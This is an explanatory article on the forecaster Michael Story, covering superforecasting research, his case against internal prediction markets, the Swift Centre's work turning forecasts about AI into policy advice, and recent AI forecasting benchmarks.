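# Michael Story on superforecasting, AI risk and forecasting for policy

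## Michael Story's career and his account of how superforecasters work

Michael Story is a forecaster and the founder of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a London organisation that makes probability estimates for decision-makers. Before that, he competed in the Good Judgment Project, a 2011 to 2015 experiment on who can predict political events, and became a managing director of Good Judgment Inc., the company that followed it. Forecasting in this field means giving a probability for a question with a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether a certain government will fall by December, and later receiving a score.

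Story has seen forecasting as a contestant, as a manager at a firm that sells forecasts, and as the head of a centre trying to make forecasting useful. He thinks forecasters have become good at answering questions but are poor at finding the ones that matter. Governments and researchers now ask the same kinds of people questions about artificial intelligence, using the same methods, so it helps to know how well those methods worked on political questions, where researchers first tested them.

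### From pundits to a tournament

Story got his start in forecasting through an email he received in 2011 as a university student, according to *Inside the Superforecasters*, a 2015 question-and-answer piece in Quillette under his own byline. The email, headed "Philip Tetlock requests your help", asked for volunteers to forecast events that bear on national security.

Tetlock, a political scientist and psychologist, had spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 predictions from 284 pundits and experts. They had to choose between set outcomes, such as whether economic growth would rise, fall or stay on trend, which left little room for evasion. On average the experts did no better than chance, and by Story's account those with the most attention from media and government did worst. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a detailed review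 for the research group AI Impacts, reports that simple extrapolation of past trends beat all of them.

Story also cites a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked political scientists to estimate the chances of events in the following year. The average estimate was 4% for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of diplomatic relations between Washington and Moscow, and 1% for a suspension for any reason. The invasion scenario cannot be more likely, because it is only one way a suspension could happen, but its vivid story raised the estimate.

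According to Story, Tetlock drew three remedies from this work: rewarding accuracy, helping people catch their own biases, and keeping track records so that better forecasters carry more weight. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, gave him the chance to try them by setting up a forecasting tournament. IARPA is a US agency that funds risky research for the intelligence services, which had failed to foresee the attacks of September 2001 and then wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In the tournament, five research teams competed against each other and a control group. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project.

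They recruited thousands of volunteers online. As Story remembers it, volunteers needed only an undergraduate degree and were paid $250 in Amazon vouchers for answering around 100 questions a year. The total was 500 questions over four years, according to 3 Takeaways, a podcast that interviewed Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment Inc. Most questions were about events between a month and a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

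### Keeping score

IARPA ranked forecasts by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it does not happen, the score is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If it happens, the score is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. Anyone who answers 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means that forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they believe.

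Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five happens. This is less of an achievement than it sounds. If 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 20% every time has perfect calibration and an average Brier score of 0.16. A second forecaster gives 80% to twenty of the questions, and sixteen of those events happen. She gives 5% to the other eighty, and four of those happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she gets a better score of 0.07 because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

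The project's published scores look twice as bad as this because, as Kokotajlo explains, the tournament used Brier's original formula, which gives exactly double the figure above on yes/no questions. On that scale, Doug Lorch, the best individual forecaster of the second year, scored 0.14 (about 0.07 on the simpler one), and random guessing scored 0.53. To match Lorch on yes/no questions, a person would have to be about 93% confident every time and right about 93% of the time.

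### What made the forecasts better

IARPA had asked teams to beat the control group's combined forecast by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. These margins are percentage reductions in Brier score. Kokotajlo attributes the gain to four sources, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

Selection made the project famous. Each year Tetlock and Mellers picked out the most accurate 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams for the following year. (Bloggers now use the word for software too, as in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but here it always means a person.) Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas about 2% would have done so by luck alone. Some of that persistence may come from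 being teamed with other superforecasters, since working in teams itself improved accuracy. But across all the volunteers, too, one year's performance correlated with the next at 0.65, which is high for human judgment.

Story thought the project's most important discovery was that some people "are just really good at forecasting", regardless of how much they know about the region in question. He called this revolutionary for intelligence agencies, nearly all of which hire by regional expertise. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* gives the example of Marc, a former US diplomat who had worked on China for many years. Marc did badly on questions about China and much better on Africa, where he had no professional experience, and still finished in the top 2% overall.

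The statistics support a milder version of the claim. The best forecasters scored higher than the rest on tests of political knowledge and intelligence. They were also more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their numbers more often. Knowing a lot about the world evidently helps, even if specialising in one part of it helps less than employers assume. Tetlock has also written that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that figure and found none.

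The evidence is clearest for training, because the project assigned it at random. A module that took under an hour to read improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%, and the effect appeared in all four years. The module taught probability, common biases and the use of base rates, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. When forecasters tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes correlated with greater accuracy. Kokotajlo suspects that this result may overstate the technique's benefit, since questions with an obvious comparison class could be easier.

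Teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals working alone. The project then combined everyone's forecasts with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records who updated often. Finally, it pushed the result towards 0% or 100%, a step known as extremizing. The reasoning is that if several people with different information each arrive at 70%, their combined information probably justifies more than 70%. An expert Kokotajlo interviewed thought extremizing had succeeded in the tournament by a fluke. One possible concern is that moving a forecast from 90% to 97% improves the score by about 0.01 if the event happens but worsens it by 0.13 if it does not.

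### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about the project is that amateurs beat intelligence professionals. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* describes Tetlock's methods as having beaten thousands of intelligence staff with access to classified information. Story was more careful in 2015, when he put the superforecasters' lead over government analysts at 30% but attributed the number to "unconfirmed leaks".

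Critics object that the two sides pooled their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. Few of them traded much, and when there is little trading, prices can be slow to reflect what traders know. The Good Judgment Project used its weighted and extremized average. A gap between the two results could therefore come from differences between the forecasters or between the pooling methods.

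Tetlock's own figures, which Kokotajlo quotes, give the objection some support. The project outperformed the analysts' market by 25 to 30%, and Tetlock remarked that superforecasters were beating the project's own market, which was open to ordinary volunteers, by about the same margin. If so, the two markets were about equally good. It is remarkable that ordinary volunteers with newspapers could match analysts who had secrets, but this does not show that the analysts were worse forecasters. Nobody learned how the analysts would have done if IARPA had picked out their best 2%, put them in teams and weighted their answers by track record.

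The tournament also had hardly any questions that ran beyond a year. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but Tetlock concedes that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In his earlier study, expert accuracy fell towards chance by five years ahead. According to a superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed, IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Good scores on such questions are weak evidence of whether the same person can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

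### Story's rule for Russia

In a podcast interview from late 2023, Telling the Future's *Michael Story on Making Useful Forecasts*, Story gave a specific account of how he gained an edge as a forecaster. On questions about whether Russia would act assertively or aggressively, he started with his fellow forecasters' probability and raised it by 10%. He assumed that their basic analysis was sound but believed that they consistently underestimated Moscow's willingness to act aggressively.

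The rule is appealing because it takes little work. Story only had to know which way his colleagues tended to be wrong, even if he knew no more about Russia than they did. Extremizing also corrects a crowd whose error has a known direction.

Story did not specify whether he meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the original figure. If he meant points, the rule is easy to test. If his colleagues say 30% on a group of questions where Russia acts 40% of the time, their average Brier score will be 0.25, and Story, at 40%, will score 0.24. That 4% improvement is slightly smaller than the one the training module produced. If Russia instead acts 30% of the time, as his colleagues predicted, they score 0.21 and he scores 0.22. The two forecasts score equally when Russia acts 35% of the time, so a ten-point correction improves the score only when his colleagues' forecasts are more than five points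 too low.

The rule therefore fails once other people learn the same lesson. Story thinks this has happened and said "the alpha in that has gone now", using investors' term for an advantage over the market. He still regards Russia as assertive, but everyone else now does too, and their forecasts already include the adjustment. The rule would also work badly for very unlikely events, because adding ten percentage points turns a 2% forecast into 12%. The evidence that it ever worked is Story's recollection that it "worked out pretty well for me", and he gave no scores from before and after he used it.

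### From Good Judgment to the Swift Centre

After the tournament, Story moved to the commercial side at Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, a monitoring tool and training. The company described him as both a Superforecaster and its managing director. By January 2022 he was complaining on Twitter that forecasters had answered more than a thousand questions and could hardly point to one answer that had changed what a customer did. That complaint led to the Swift Centre. He told Telling the Future that researchers know a good deal about choosing and training forecasters, putting them in teams and combining their answers, but that decision-makers rarely arrive with a list of questions that only need probabilities.

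Story incorporated the Centre in March 2022. Its first backer was the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had launched a month earlier. *Mantic Monday 7/11/22* (2022), a forecasting round-up on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that "it looks like Future Fund spent $2 million making this happen." The Centre promised forecasts with explanations from a panel of superforecasters and finance professionals, and had by then published two reports, one on monkeypox and one on Ukraine.

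Four months later, on 11 November 2022, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others were trying to return grants before a court could order them to. The $2 million is therefore best read as the size of the award, since the Centre may have received or kept less.

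The Centre survived, and at the end of 2022 Forecasting Newsletter reported that it had published a report on what would follow if Russia used a nuclear weapon and was accepting commissions. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, later recommended $200,000 for a series of forecasting workshops with British policymakers and a public report on them. It also paid $115,200 under a separate contract for forecasts about alternatives to animal products. Together the two amounts come to a little under a sixth of what the Future Fund had awarded.

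## Deciding whether an organisation should run its own tournament or market

Story complained about unused forecasts in a January 2022 Twitter thread, part of which Telling the Future later reproduced. His explanation was that most people with a stake in forecasting projects cared more about telling good forecasters and methods from bad ones than about reading forecasts they could act on.

An organisation that wants better forecasts could hold a tournament among its staff or open an internal prediction market, where staff trade contracts on the firm's future. Story nearly always advises against both. His essay *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* is undated, but he probably published it around 7 December 2022, the date of a tweet linked in a reader's comment. It gives five objections: these systems are accurate about things people care less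 about, they answer questions too late to warn anyone, they reveal more about the participants than about the world, they cost a lot, and most staff dislike them.

A year earlier, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), of the forecasting group Samotsvety, had given similar advice to Upstart, an AI lending company interested in such a market. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* lists more than 25 well-known organisations that had tried one, including Google, Microsoft and Ford. Most soon gave it up. The three were much more confident that this had happened than about why.

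### How a question drifts

A government might want to know how worried to be about North Korea or what to do about it, but nobody can score answers to those questions. Story's example of a scorable question is whether North Korea will test-launch an intercontinental ballistic missile that "flies for more than 900 miles" before 31 October 2024.

Turning the worry into a question about a missile takes several steps, and each one loses something. Narrowing the worry to a military threat leaves out a famine or the collapse of the regime. The question then uses a missile test to represent the threat, because outsiders can see one. It also needs a distance and a deadline to prevent arguments about the result. A test could show that a missile has the range to reach America, yet count as a "no" because the missile was fired almost straight up and came down 600 miles away. The wording also allows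 the organisers to measure the path through the air, in which case the same test could count as a "yes".

Story says this pressure comes from the players, who "just want a fair and fun field to compete in". Yagudin and colleagues found the same difficulty with a simpler question about who will control the US Senate. Someone has to decide how to count a 50–50 split, independents who side with one party, and senators who defy their own party. A firm rule settles these cases but can leave people forecasting "a strange slice of reality".

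But some questions that firms care about are easy to score. A market at Siemens predicted that a software project would miss its deadline, while the firm's planning tools suggested it could finish on time. A market at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales more accurately than the company's usual process did. A study of three firms found that market forecasts had up to 25% lower squared error than experts' forecasts. So Story's objection is too broad if it is about subject matter.

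A prediction market is useful to a firm only if its forecasts could change a decision. Suppose that delaying a product launch costs $200,000, and launching a product that is not ready costs $1 million. The firm should delay if the chance of the product not being ready is above 20%. If managers already put it at 40%, a market forecast of 60% is worth nothing to them, however accurate it is, because they were going to delay anyway. An accurate forecast of 10% would lead them to launch instead, saving $100,000 on average.

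### Warnings and track records

Someone has to suspect a problem before they can write a question about it. Story thinks the most valuable forecasts are often warnings about risks that the decision-maker had not considered, and a system limited to narrow questions excludes them. The corporate successes do little to counter this, since managers at Siemens already knew about their deadline and learned from the market only how much to worry about it.

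Story also points out that the Good Judgment Project was a study of people. He has never heard anyone mention its forecasts except in anecdotes about the forecasters.

An organisation will not learn much from a small tournament about which of its staff have good judgment. Suppose each of a series of events has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster says 70% every time, and another, slightly overconfident, says 80%. The first will have a better Brier score by 0.01 on average, but it takes about 340 unrelated questions before that gap is twice the typical error from luck. Larger differences in skill take fewer questions to detect. Yagudin and colleagues also warn that company markets may have too few questions to score people properly, and that overconfident traders may distort prices until they run out of money.

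### Who pays and who plays

Story puts the cost of an internal system at six figures or more. This covers software, someone to run the project and keep people interested, prizes or funds for the market, and a great deal of time to write and check questions. Players' wages are a further cost. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that a single market would take $1,000 to $40,000 in wages if 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, each spent one to four hours on it. They roughly guess that Google's markets took $1.5 million in wages, although staff took part during time that Google allowed for side projects.

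In the December 2023 podcast, Story applied the same test to forecasting in general. If a forecast costs more than it is worth to the person deciding, he said, "then we're wasting our time". He rejected the common idea that a market provides forecasts for free. Traders do not trade to inform whoever opened the market, so they need another reward, such as money or fun. People who have run corporate markets nearly always tell him that staff will trade for fun, but that markets on whether a deal will close or a merger will go through are "just dead".

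He also cited Britain in reply to Americans who thought legal prediction markets would spread everywhere. The markets are legal there, but hardly anyone trades in the more unusual ones on Betfair Exchange, a large gambling site. Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) has since put total trading on prediction markets at around $500 billion a year, though its examples of what people trade on were basketball players' statistics and the price of bitcoin five minutes ahead. Story underestimated the demand for betting, but he was right that it would not supply the information decision-makers need.

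Few employees enjoy forecasting. Story thinks a firm with 100,000 staff can cope with this, because it needs only the keenest 100 or so. At that rate, a firm with 2,000 staff would find only two. Keen forecasters can also spend too much time on it. Lifland admits he spent more time on forecasting sites than seemed best, to improve his score. He and his co-authors worry about morale, because a market creates winners and losers among colleagues, and anyone who has bet on a project's failure has a reason to hope it fails.

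### Story's exceptions

Story would use a tournament or market where people have strong incentives to lie, or where emotion leads them into honest mistakes. Penalties for being wrong deter some liars immediately and gradually remove those who are honestly mistaken. His example is a disease outbreak, when institutions protect themselves and politics limits what people can say. But a project manager reporting on his own deadline can face the same pressures, so the exception may cover more of a company's ordinary work than Story suggests. Staff would need anonymity, which costs extra, and Yagudin and colleagues doubt that small prizes would persuade people to reveal what they are afraid to tell their managers.

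He would also use a tournament to find talent. Story compares tournaments to the ancient Olympics, where winning at wrestling showed that a man would be useful in battle, even though no sensible soldier would have fought a battle by wrestling. During the Covid pandemic, his superforecaster friends saw early that a vaccine was coming and had useful things to say about masks and quarantines. They shared most of these insights on Twitter, in private briefings and in group chats, not in their official forecasts.

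### Bureaucracy as a rival explanation

Story was partly answering a paper on why intelligence agencies had not adopted these tools. The paper's explanations were bureaucratic politics, leaders' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms can do. He accepts that such things matter but calls the emphasis on them "self-serving on the part of the forecasting community". Keen leaders often ask him for help, and he still tells them not to go ahead. In the podcast he added that institutions that tried forecasting and then dropped it clearly had no cultural objection to it.

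That last inference goes too far. Running a trial shows that a firm had heard of markets and was willing to start one. Politics may start to matter only later, when the market gives poor odds to a director's favourite project. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yagudin and colleagues quote, argues that people who volunteer to run a hiring committee often want a candidate who suits their own allies, and a market on who would be best for the company would get in their way. Google's first market closed after its main advocates left, which could be because it threatened people and needed protectors, or because it was not worth the trouble.

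Sempere has a good argument for Story's side. Companies readily buy software that predicts sales or supply problems, even though its predictions can also embarrass managers, so he suspects that internal markets fail because they take a lot of work and help little. Lifland is less sure that firms are efficient enough for their choices to prove much, and Google did later open a new market. Why managers ignore forecasts matters less to an organisation deciding whether to run a market than whether they will, because a system they ignore is a waste of money even if their reasons are bad.

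### The 2026 dispute over funding

Four years after Story's thread, Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold, made the same complaint about charitable money. He estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and named the Swift Centre among the recipients. He could find hardly any case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas malaria charities can count the lives they have saved.

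Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and co-founded it with Tetlock and others, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026). He wrote that the Institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish most of the details. In his clearest public example, the Institute's forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. This partly inspired Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

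This is a case of a forecast affecting a decision, which Story had struggled to find. But the customer already paid for forecasting work, so it was unusually receptive, and Rosenberg did not show that the decision turned out well. He concedes that the impact of forecasting has been "far from the dream" he had. A company can find out whether forecasts change its decisions more easily than a philanthropist can, by writing down what it would have done without each one.

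### What cheap AI forecasts change

Story's objections about cost and unpopularity assume that forecasts come from people, who need pay and entertainment, rather than from AI systems, which need neither. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked a program from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. He estimated that a human team would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. One human superforecaster he asked said 5 to 10%.

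The accuracy of such systems has risen quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Earlier in 2026 superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from public forecasting sites, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. In July the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters' median on those questions. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on the benchmark's other questions, which come from data series such as share prices.

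Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated them, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. It also objected that many of the questions were trivial, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Story has made the same complaint about tournaments, and here it applies to a test for machines.

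Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that had reliably beaten the price it was given. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the objection applies to them as well as to the systems. It matters to a company because anyone can look up a public price for free, but no such price exists for the company's own deadlines.

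A newer contest avoids the outdated human forecasts. On 1 December 2026, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The margin of error was roughly six points either way, so the result is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the professionals in the new contest still finished above every individual bot.

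Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, but AI is weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts about a year earlier, and that experts still rated the systems below top superforecasters in November. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a firm's sales may fall in years when it cuts prices because it does so when demand is weak, not because lower prices put customers off.

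Cheap AI forecasts therefore remove most of Story's objection about cost, at least on topics that public sources cover. They also remove the problem of unpopularity, since a firm no longer needs players. Late questions become less of a problem too, because at $8 each a firm can ask 1,000 questions for $8,000, including some about risks it thinks unlikely, and look into any surprising answers. Someone still has to think of the risks to ask about.

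Question drift remains a problem in another form. A firm with no players to please can ask what it really wants to know, but nobody can score the answers to vague questions, so the firm will not know how far to trust them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. He thinks decision-makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. AI can at least answer these follow-up questions cheaply.

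Story's point that tournaments mostly reveal things about people still holds, and it is now the best reason to run one. A firm that wants to find good forecasters could give its staff about 100 questions a year, as the Good Judgment Project did with its forecasters. The other remaining reason is to learn what only the staff know, but the evidence for this is discouraging. A review of experiments, cited by Yagudin and colleagues, found that markets absorb public information much better than private information.

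Lifland's advice to Upstart was to begin with whatever takes the least staff time, such as the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read each other's reasons and then revise. A full internal tournament or market is probably worth running for its forecasts only if:

- a manager has said in advance which decision the forecast could change, and at what probability;
- staff know something that documents, public markets and AI systems do not, and have a reason to keep quiet about it in meetings;
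- the questions have clear answers that arrive soon, as with project deadlines and product reviews;
- enough people want to take part, and they can do so anonymously;
- the decision is valuable enough to cover a six-figure cost as well as the staff's time.

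## Turning forecasts about AI into advice for policymakers

Story founded the Swift Centre to try an alternative to tournaments. At the end of *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he describes combining a tournament, where people must commit to numbers, with a private briefing, where people of good judgment explain how they see a problem. James Newport, the Centre's executive director and a former Treasury adviser, has written much of its published work on AI policy.

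### The Centre's procedure

Turning forecasts into policy advice starts with the person making the decision. Newport writes in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* (2026) that senior officials often do not know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools tell him that their users want help finding the right questions more than they want a probability. At a conference in June 2026, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said researchers should start from questions policymakers care about, because starting from the academic literature may lead them to less useful ones (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

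The next step is to choose one large topic. Story's examples were whether Russia would use a nuclear bomb in Ukraine and what would probably follow if it did. A panel of well-calibrated forecasters then breaks the topic into smaller questions. Unlike tournament forecasters, they can add a question about a risk that nobody else has considered. On AI and biological weapons, a panel might ask whether police will catch someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, and how long health officials would take to notice an unusual outbreak.

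Many of the questions are conditional, because a decision-maker needs to compare the outcomes of different choices. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the same conference as Karger, judges disaster planning by whether 4,000 people die or 100,000. A panel using her standard would forecast deaths with and without each precaution, as well as the chance of a disaster.

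The forecasters also write comments explaining their numbers. If the comments show that a forecast depends on AI companies keeping their current safeguards, an official can tell that the forecast is out of date when a company drops them.

### Why a minister needs more than one number

Suppose a minister is considering a rule that AI companies must test their models before release. Forecasters give a serious accident a 10% chance without the rule and 6% with it, and they think the rule has a 50% chance of becoming law. Their overall forecast of an accident is therefore 8%. That could be an excellent forecast, but it does not help the minister choose, because it averages the risks with and without the rule.

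The two conditional forecasts look more useful, but the four-point gap between them may not be the rule's effect, because the circumstances in which the rule would pass may differ from those in which it would fail. For example, governments tend to pass rules when a danger is already visible. If the gap were the rule's effect and an accident would cost £10 billion, cutting the risk by four points would be worth £400 million, and she should support the rule if it cost less than that.

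The table gives two invented explanations for the same pair of forecasts. Within each explanation, the two situations are equally likely.

| Explanation | Situation | Chance the rule passes | Accident without rule | Accident with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible danger leads to the rule | Danger is visible | 80% | 18% | 7% |
| | Danger is not visible | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Capable governments pass the rule | Government is capable | 75% | 4% | 4% |
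| | Government is not capable | 25% | 12% | 12% |

If visible danger prompts the rule, four-fifths of the cases where it passes are dangerous, compared with one-fifth of the cases where it doesn't. The chance of an accident is then 6% with the rule (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 2%) and 10% without it (0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8%), a difference of four points. But the rule cuts the risk by 11 points when the danger is visible and by six when it is not, an average of 8.5 points, worth £850 million.

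The forecasts could also be 6% with the rule and 10% without it if the rule has no effect. Accidents would be rarer where it passes only because capable governments are more likely to pass it. Spending £600 million on the rule would be a bargain if it prevents accidents, but a waste of money if it has no effect. The forecasters could be perfectly calibrated in either case, so the minister could not tell from their track record which explanation was right.

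One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for each situation. If the danger is already visible, the minister can compare 18% with 7% and ignore the other cases. This works only for differences that the panel has thought of. Another remedy is to ask what would happen if the rule passed or failed by accident, say because one member of parliament missed the vote. The panel can also say directly what it thinks the rule would cause, but nobody can fully check the answer, because the rule will either pass or fail and only one of the two forecasts can be scored. The forecasters' written comments can show whether they think the rule would work or merely expect it to pass in safer times.

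### Getting advice to a minister

Newport describes policy as two predictions: what the future is likely to be, and how an intervention would change it. He thinks policy reports rarely spell out either, and that most of them come too early in the process to affect a decision. He divides that process, in central government, into eight stages:

1. Identification: someone notices an issue.
2. Oxygen: researchers, campaigners and companies draw attention to it.
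3. Monitoring: officials start to follow it and discuss whether to take it further.
4. Escalation: officials write to senior leaders about it.
5. Steer: the leaders tell them to ignore it, keep watching or bring options.
6. Advice: officials write up the options and recommend one.
7. Decision: the leader chooses.
8. Implementation: officials draft a law, build a business case or open a consultation.

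Newport thinks most work on AI safety goes into the first two stages. He says he has had great success going straight to the sixth or even the eighth, by handing over finished advice or a drafted law. An idea can lose its meaning or priority each time one group passes it to another, and a finished document avoids several of those handovers. It also suits busy officials, who Newport says may get 15 minutes with a brief and two days to decide what to recommend.

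Newport's own remarks about think tanks count against part of this. He says the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, has published the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative party are in government. If he is right, access matters more than format, and a stranger's four-page memo may do no better than a long report. Newport's years in the Treasury may explain some of his success. An outsider who brings a drafted law also skips the stages at which officials would have asked whether the problem needed a law.

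Even a minister who reads the advice may not want probabilities in it. Newport expects senior officials or the minister's private office would send back a raw percentage as too technical, and he recalls ministers who "couldn't read a graph properly". He thinks numbers are most useful earlier, among the people drafting the advice. Two officials who both call something "likely" may believe they agree, but asking each for a number may reveal that they are 40 percentage points apart.

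Newport considers this process a victory if it exposes hidden risks, even when the final advice "looks the same". That is reasonable if he means that the memo contains no percentages. But if he means that the recommendation has not changed, he is describing something close to Story's 2022 complaint about unused forecasts.

Newport also argues that decision-makers do not care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. That is probably true when colleagues' estimates are 40 points apart. But in the testing-rule example, a two-point difference is worth £200 million, half the rule's apparent benefit. Small differences matter most for harms that are unlikely and very costly, which include many of the AI risks that governments ask about.

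### The 2026 AI policy challenge

In February 2026 the Centre invited the public to try writing advice of this kind. Its professional forecasters supplied five forecasts with detailed reasons, all on events in the next 18 to 24 months. The subjects were:

- how much AI agents would be able to do on their own;
- changes to British jobs in finance and IT;
- a crash in the AI market;
- decisions by G20 countries on weapons that act without human control;
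- biological threats that language models help someone create.

Participants chose one forecast and wrote to a particular political leader about it, using a four-page template that Newport had based on the submissions British ministers receive. They described the background, set out up to three options with the costs, risks and practical steps of each, and recommended one. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why. Newport also wanted to give people who had finished an AI policy course something to do other than take another one.

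The Centre received 29 entries. The judges had experience in energy, national security, the military, international affairs and AI policy, in Britain and the United States. The entries Newport singled out included advice on India's exposure to a crash in AI chips, a British military doctrine for autonomous weapons, and an argument that the state should develop its own AI tools for cyberattacks.

The challenge showed that people outside government will write short, specific advice if someone gives them a forecast and a form to fill in. Every participant had the forecasts, so the challenge could not test whether having them improved the advice. The Centre could test this by giving the forecasts to half the writers and only the topics to the rest, then asking officials to grade the advice without knowing which writers had the forecasts.

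There is also little sign so far that the advice influenced anyone. When Newport announced the results at the end of April, the plan to get the best entries to decision-makers had not yet been carried out. Andy Burnham then became prime minister, and was in office by 20 July, the date of a photograph in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The government has also disbanded its science and technology department and set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to Coleman and Lawrence in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. One drawback of starting at the sixth stage is that advice written for one minister goes out of date when that minister leaves, whereas research on the underlying problem may still be useful to the successor.

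### Who uses the Centre's forecasts

The disbanded department had been one of the Centre's clients. Newport has also run workshops and small projects with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, and has worked with the research group GovAI and with leading AI companies. On his forum profile, under the name JamesN, he mentions work with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

The Centre's sources of funding are in dispute. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* listed it among organisations that had received millions of dollars for research and teaching. Newport replied that the Centre had not received millions, and that most of its earnings came from organisations that wanted forecasts for their own decisions. If so, this income is better evidence of demand than a grant would be, since clients who spend their own money presumably expect to use the forecasts. Newport added that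 he was advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy, but he did not say which minister or what had changed as a result.

He has also struggled to fund work that officials wanted. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, he recalls that the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were interested in workshops. He could not find funding for them, or for the six months that procurement would have taken. A year later he was helping the Swift Centre with a funded study of what stops governments from using forecasts, though he felt he already knew the answer. Meanwhile, he says, funders put tens of millions of dollars into forecasting platforms and reports that hardly any decision-maker reads.

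### The Centre's AI questions for 2026

In January 2026 the news site UnHerd published ten questions from the Centre for the year, five of them about technology. Newport (2026) explained why each mattered and what the forecasters thought, but gave no probabilities, so readers cannot calculate a Brier score for the forecasts even once the outcomes are known.

One question was whether "any, or all" of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would sell shares to the public in 2026. The answer to "any" is yes, because Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). "All" requires all three to list within the year, so a forecaster would need to give it a separate probability. The article said only that it "may be possible" for all three to list.

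Newport wrote that a listing would very likely be the largest technology listing since Alibaba's or Saudi Aramco's, and the size of Anthropic's offering bears him out. He also wrote that it would force the company to reveal its costs, which was a safe claim, since the law requires disclosure from companies that sell shares to the public.

Another question was whether an AI system would score more than 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. The average person scores 60 to 65%, by Newport's figures. The best AI score at the time was 54%, by Poetiq, a six-person company whose program uses other companies' models. The question's heading refers to an "AI system", which would include such a program, but the explanation is about what it would mean if "a model" reached 85%. If a program like Poetiq's reached 85% before any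 model did on its own, forecasters could argue about whether the answer was yes. Resolution criteria are meant to prevent such arguments, though Newport complained three months later that forecasters spend too much time on the criteria.

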